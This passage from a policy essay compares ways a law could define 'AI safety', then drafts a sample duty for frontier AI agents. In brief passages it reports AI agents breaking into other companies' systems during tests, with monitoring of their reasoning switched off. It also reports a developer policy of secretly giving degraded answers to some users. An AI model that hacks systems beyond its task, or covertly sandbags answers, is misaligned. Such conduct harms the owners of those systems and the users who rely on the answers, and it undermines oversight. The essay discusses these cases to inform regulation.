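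The main objection is that if "safety" covers everything, a court has little to apply. This is also one of the dangers of the concept creep that Fearnley and Habli describe. The proceedings mention the question of whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. Suppose a carmaker adds heavy steel that prevents 100 deaths in crashes, but the extra fuel causes 120 deaths from pollution. A broad definition counts both, so the car has become less safe overall. But a crash inspector couldn't discover this, and a judge would have to rely on the sector's thresholds, rather than the definition, to decide whether the carmaker had broken the law.

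A broad meaning therefore works for naming a research fund or stating a law's purpose, but it is a poor basis for imposing fines.

### Reserving it for catastrophes

Courts can make a company pay for most harms after they happen, but compensation is little use after a disaster that kills millions. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) would allow rules aimed at a technology itself only under three conditions: rules that ignore the technology are impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the rules outweigh their harms. It argues that the catastrophic risks of general-purpose AI justify such rules. Reserving "safety" for these risks would limit exceptional regulatory powers to the dangers that justify them.

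There is even some international agreement on what counts as a catastrophe. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) sets the threshold at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, and finds this consistent with California's SB 53 and the top tier of China's emergency plan for natural disasters. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites another definition that requires thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. An attack that killed 500 people and did little other damage would be a catastrophe only by the first definition.

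A casualty threshold leaves out smaller harms, such as a suicide that a chatbot encouraged. It also specifies how bad a harm must be, but not how likely it may be. A law that defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths doesn't settle whether a one-in-100 chance of one each year is acceptable. If the developer decides that, it can comply while the risk stays high. Lawmakers can keep the threshold and call the subject "catastrophic risk", as SB 53 does in its definitions.

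### Replacing it with "responsible AI"

Andrew Ng (2025), in *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*, proposes dropping the phrase "AI safety". Ng, a computer scientist who helped start Google Brain and Coursera, wants to stamp out harmful applications, such as sexual deepfakes and unsafe medical diagnoses. But he thinks the safety of AI, like that of a laptop, depends on how someone uses it. In his view, "responsible AI" puts the duty on the people who build and use applications, while "AI safety" led governments at the Bletchley summit to waste time on science fiction.

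Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, takes a similar view. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he urged lawmakers to regulate products when he spoke at a meeting on AI hosted by King Charles in September 2026. Regulating products has a practical advantage, since regulators of medicine and transport already know what can go wrong in their industries.

Ng accepts that some products are unsafe because of how people build them, such as an aeroplane that is likely to crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot. But this exception may cover the most worrying AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test run by OpenAI's staff, although nobody had chosen that application. The laptop is also a doubtful example, because manufacturers have recalled laptop batteries that caught fire.

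The case for the proposal also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century. If he is right, a vocabulary that neglects the danger does little harm. But it could be a serious mistake if the chance is 1%, which is 100,000 times as high. Lawmakers don't have to choose between the two concerns. Constantin points out that a single explanatory note in the EU's AI Act lists major accidents and disinformation alongside loss of control and models that copy themselves.

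"Responsible" is also no easier for a court to apply than "safe". A hospital could act responsibly and still harm its patients because a supplier hid a flaw. The word does draw attention to people's decisions, which incident reports often leave out. But a developer could publish a list of principles for responsible AI and change very little.

### Aiming at resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on what happens after something goes wrong. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they adopt a definition of resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". When worms spread across the early internet and did billions of dollars of damage, software companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and automated their testing. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Governments can also intervene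 in the later steps of a biological attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These defences work whether an attacker uses an American model, a foreign one, a stolen one or none at all.

They sort the measures into four groups. Three should help whatever AI turns out to be like:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building expertise in government and funding research on risks
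- setting up early warnings, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers

The fourth group includes promoting competition and open models. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still pursue the measures, but cautiously and with readiness to change course.

The strongest objection to relying on resilience is that nobody recovers from extinction. Another is that resilience needs many organisations to act, including schools and small hospitals with little money for computer security. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government isn't known for competence at this kind of work, and note that it has taken little concrete action even on measures that both sides of the debate support.

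Defining AI safety as resilience would also leave developers without a clear duty. A court can enforce a rule to report incidents, but not a general instruction to help society cope. Resilience is better as an aim for governments, and it can change which systems count as safe. If hospitals fix their software, the chance that a given model helps someone shut down a hospital may fall below the acceptable limit, even though the model hasn't changed.

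### Allowing only a complete claim

Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The definition alone is little more precise than the older ones it builds on, but Habli explains what each part requires. "Use" includes the equipment, the people and the organisation around the AI. Stating the risk means naming a hazard, such as a car misreading a "slow down" sign in fog. "Unacceptable" raises the question "to whom and given what else". Since nobody can be certain that a system meets the definition, a safety claim should come with a degree of confidence.

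A regulator could apply this by requiring anyone who calls a system safe to fill in the details. "This medical assistant is safe" might become "When nurses use this assistant to check adult doses, and a pharmacist confirms each answer, it contributes to serious harm in no more than one in 100,000 checks. We have 95% confidence in this figure, and the health regulator has accepted it." To support that claim, a tester would need about 300,000 representative checks without a serious harm. A court could then determine whether the longer statement was true.

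The main objection is that nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model. Habli notes that developers of these models often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose. A company could also make a precise but misleading claim, for example by calling a chatbot safe for adults when it knows many of its users are children. The regulator would therefore have to choose which uses a claim must cover, including foreseeable misuse. Habli also wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in judging what is acceptable.

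| Proposal | Can a court apply it? | Does it cover the intended harms? | Can a developer comply on paper while risk stays high? | Is it clear who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep "safety" broad | Only with further rules | Yes | Yes, by choosing which harms to reduce | No |
| Reserve it for catastrophes | Easily after a disaster, with difficulty before | Only the largest | Yes, if it sets the acceptable probability | No |
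| "Responsible AI" | Only with further rules | Mostly those from applications | Yes, by publishing principles | No |
| Resilience | Only through specific duties | Most, but not extinction | Yes, by leaving the work to others | No, many bodies share the work |
| Complete claims only | Yes | Those that the claim lists | Less easily, if outsiders check | Yes |

### Whether safety rules concentrate power

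Some critics think any strong safety law would do more harm than good. In September 2026 the libertarian magazine Reason published Matthew Petti's "The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe", which argues that would-be regulators, including AI companies' own leaders, are trying to keep the technology in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". Petti says banning uncontrolled research would deprive the public of knowledge about AI and of the tools to defend against its harmful uses. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) made a similar argument, adding that ruthless groups could steal the models that everyone else had lost access to.

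A common charge is that AI companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that "pull up the ladder", as Ng put it in 2023. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives good evidence against this. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

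But sincere people can still write rules that protect large companies, and Alexander's evidence about motives doesn't rule this out. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in tests and paperwork. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million.

The charge is also stronger when it comes from people who take the danger seriously. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects to letting a few companies decide who may work on the most advanced systems. Anthropic, for example, adopted a policy under which it could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model, then reversed it after criticism. Konwinski mainly objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. Mistral, a French developer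 of open models, likewise objects to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else", in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

These are good arguments against leaving safety to the largest developers, but not against every safety law. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, so repealing SB 53 wouldn't allow a university to train one. Laws can also make AI more open by requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks and report their accidents. Lawmakers can exempt small companies from most duties, as California does, and pay for independent tests so that developers with little money can show that their models are safe.

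Open models are the hardest case because nobody can recall them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of openness, with developers releasing more as they show they can control the risks. Asawa and Gonzalez (2026), in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, want well-funded public-interest institutions that could study the most advanced systems without publishing everything. They point out that the companies still decide which outside evaluators get access and how much the public learns. These proposals would still restrict some research, and Petti is right to count that as a drawback. Whether the restriction is justified depends on how dangerous the particular model is, which is another reason to prefer specific duties to a general ban.

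### Rewriting "frontier models must be safe"

If a law's only duty were that "frontier models must be safe", a court would have to supply the rest, and judges may disagree about how. Even the US Supreme Court justices who rejected the benzene limit had different reasons. Lewis Powell wanted evidence of a significant risk and costs reasonably related to the benefits, while William Rehnquist objected that Congress should have chosen the level itself.

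A version for AI agents might read as follows, with figures that are only examples:

> A developer may run frontier models as agents that can execute code, in tests or for customers, only while the regulator finds that they meet these limits. The chance that any of the developer's agents breaks into someone else's computers must be at most 1 in 100 a year. The chance that such a break-in kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, must be at most 1 in 5,000 a year. The developer must reduce both risks further where reasonably practicable. The regulator must consider the agents together with their tools, safeguards and supervisors. The developer must provide a safety case, records showing that its safeguards are running, and access for independent evaluators. It must report any break-in within 72 hours and suspend the agents involved until the regulator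 has reviewed the cause.

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents hacked into a German website in May 2026. This duty would have required the company to report the break-in and suspend those agents. The records would also have shown that monitoring of the models' reasoning was off. Under the original five words, OpenAI could have answered that it had tested its sandbox and believed it was safe.

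No developer could prove from its record that it meets these limits, since proving even the looser one would take about 300 years without a break-in. A few break-ins, however, can show that developers are not meeting a limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported in 2026 that their models had hacked real systems. If ten developers had each met the looser limit, and their failures were independent, the chance of three or more having a break-in in one year would be about one in 9,000.

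The rewritten duty also makes several political choices visible:

| Part of the duty | Choice that lawmakers have to defend |
|---|---|
| System | Whether the developer must answer for its staff and tools as well as its model |
| Use | Whether the state may inspect private research before anyone sells a product |
| Harms | Why this law covers break-ins but leaves bias and self-harm to others |
| Tolerated level | How many disasters the public should be prepared to bear |
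| Evidence | Whether the developer or the public bears the cost when the evidence is unclear |
| Deciding body | Whether an official may overrule a developer, and who may overrule the official |

The tolerated level is probably the most uncomfortable of these. The British limit for a single industrial site is a one in 5,000 chance of disaster a year. If ten developers each ran that risk for fifty years, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10%. Voters might find this far too high, or might accept it for the sake of new medicines, but they can't debate it while the law requires only that AI be "safe".

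The longer duty has drawbacks. It covers only one kind of danger, so help with biological weapons would need a separate duty. The regulator could approve a bad safety case, though the public record would at least show who approved it and why. Figures in a statute also go out of date, but letting the regulator change them freely would invite Rehnquist's objection. As a compromise, the legislature could set the limits and review them every year or two, while the regulator updates the required tests.

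### One definition or several

All AI laws could share a basic definition of AI safety, such as Habli's, and the same meanings of "hazard", "risk" and "incident". A company could then use one set of records for several regulators. Countries can also align their definitions, as the EU did when it aligned its definition of an AI system with that of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Every law could also require each safety duty to specify the same six details. A shared threshold for catastrophes would help governments warn each other of serious incidents.

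The details have to differ from one use of AI to another. A program that misses one tumour in 20 may be worth using if doctors miss two, but nobody would fly in an aircraft whose controls failed on one flight in 20. A health regulator can judge the tumour program but has no particular skill in judging whether an agent will escape from a sandbox. Wang found a mismatch between two American texts on AI safety. It would cause little trouble if each text specified the harms it covers, but a good deal of trouble if a company could quote whichever verdict it preferred.

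Some laws should not use the word "safety". A law against biased hiring should forbid unjustified discrimination, because a tool can treat women unfairly without raising anyone's risk of injury. Consumer law should keep the ordinary meaning of "safe", since its purpose is to hold companies to what customers understood their claims to mean. An AI law that gives "safe" a technical meaning should limit that meaning to the law itself. Otherwise, a company that met a regulator's limit for catastrophic risk might tell parents that the government had found its chatbot safe.
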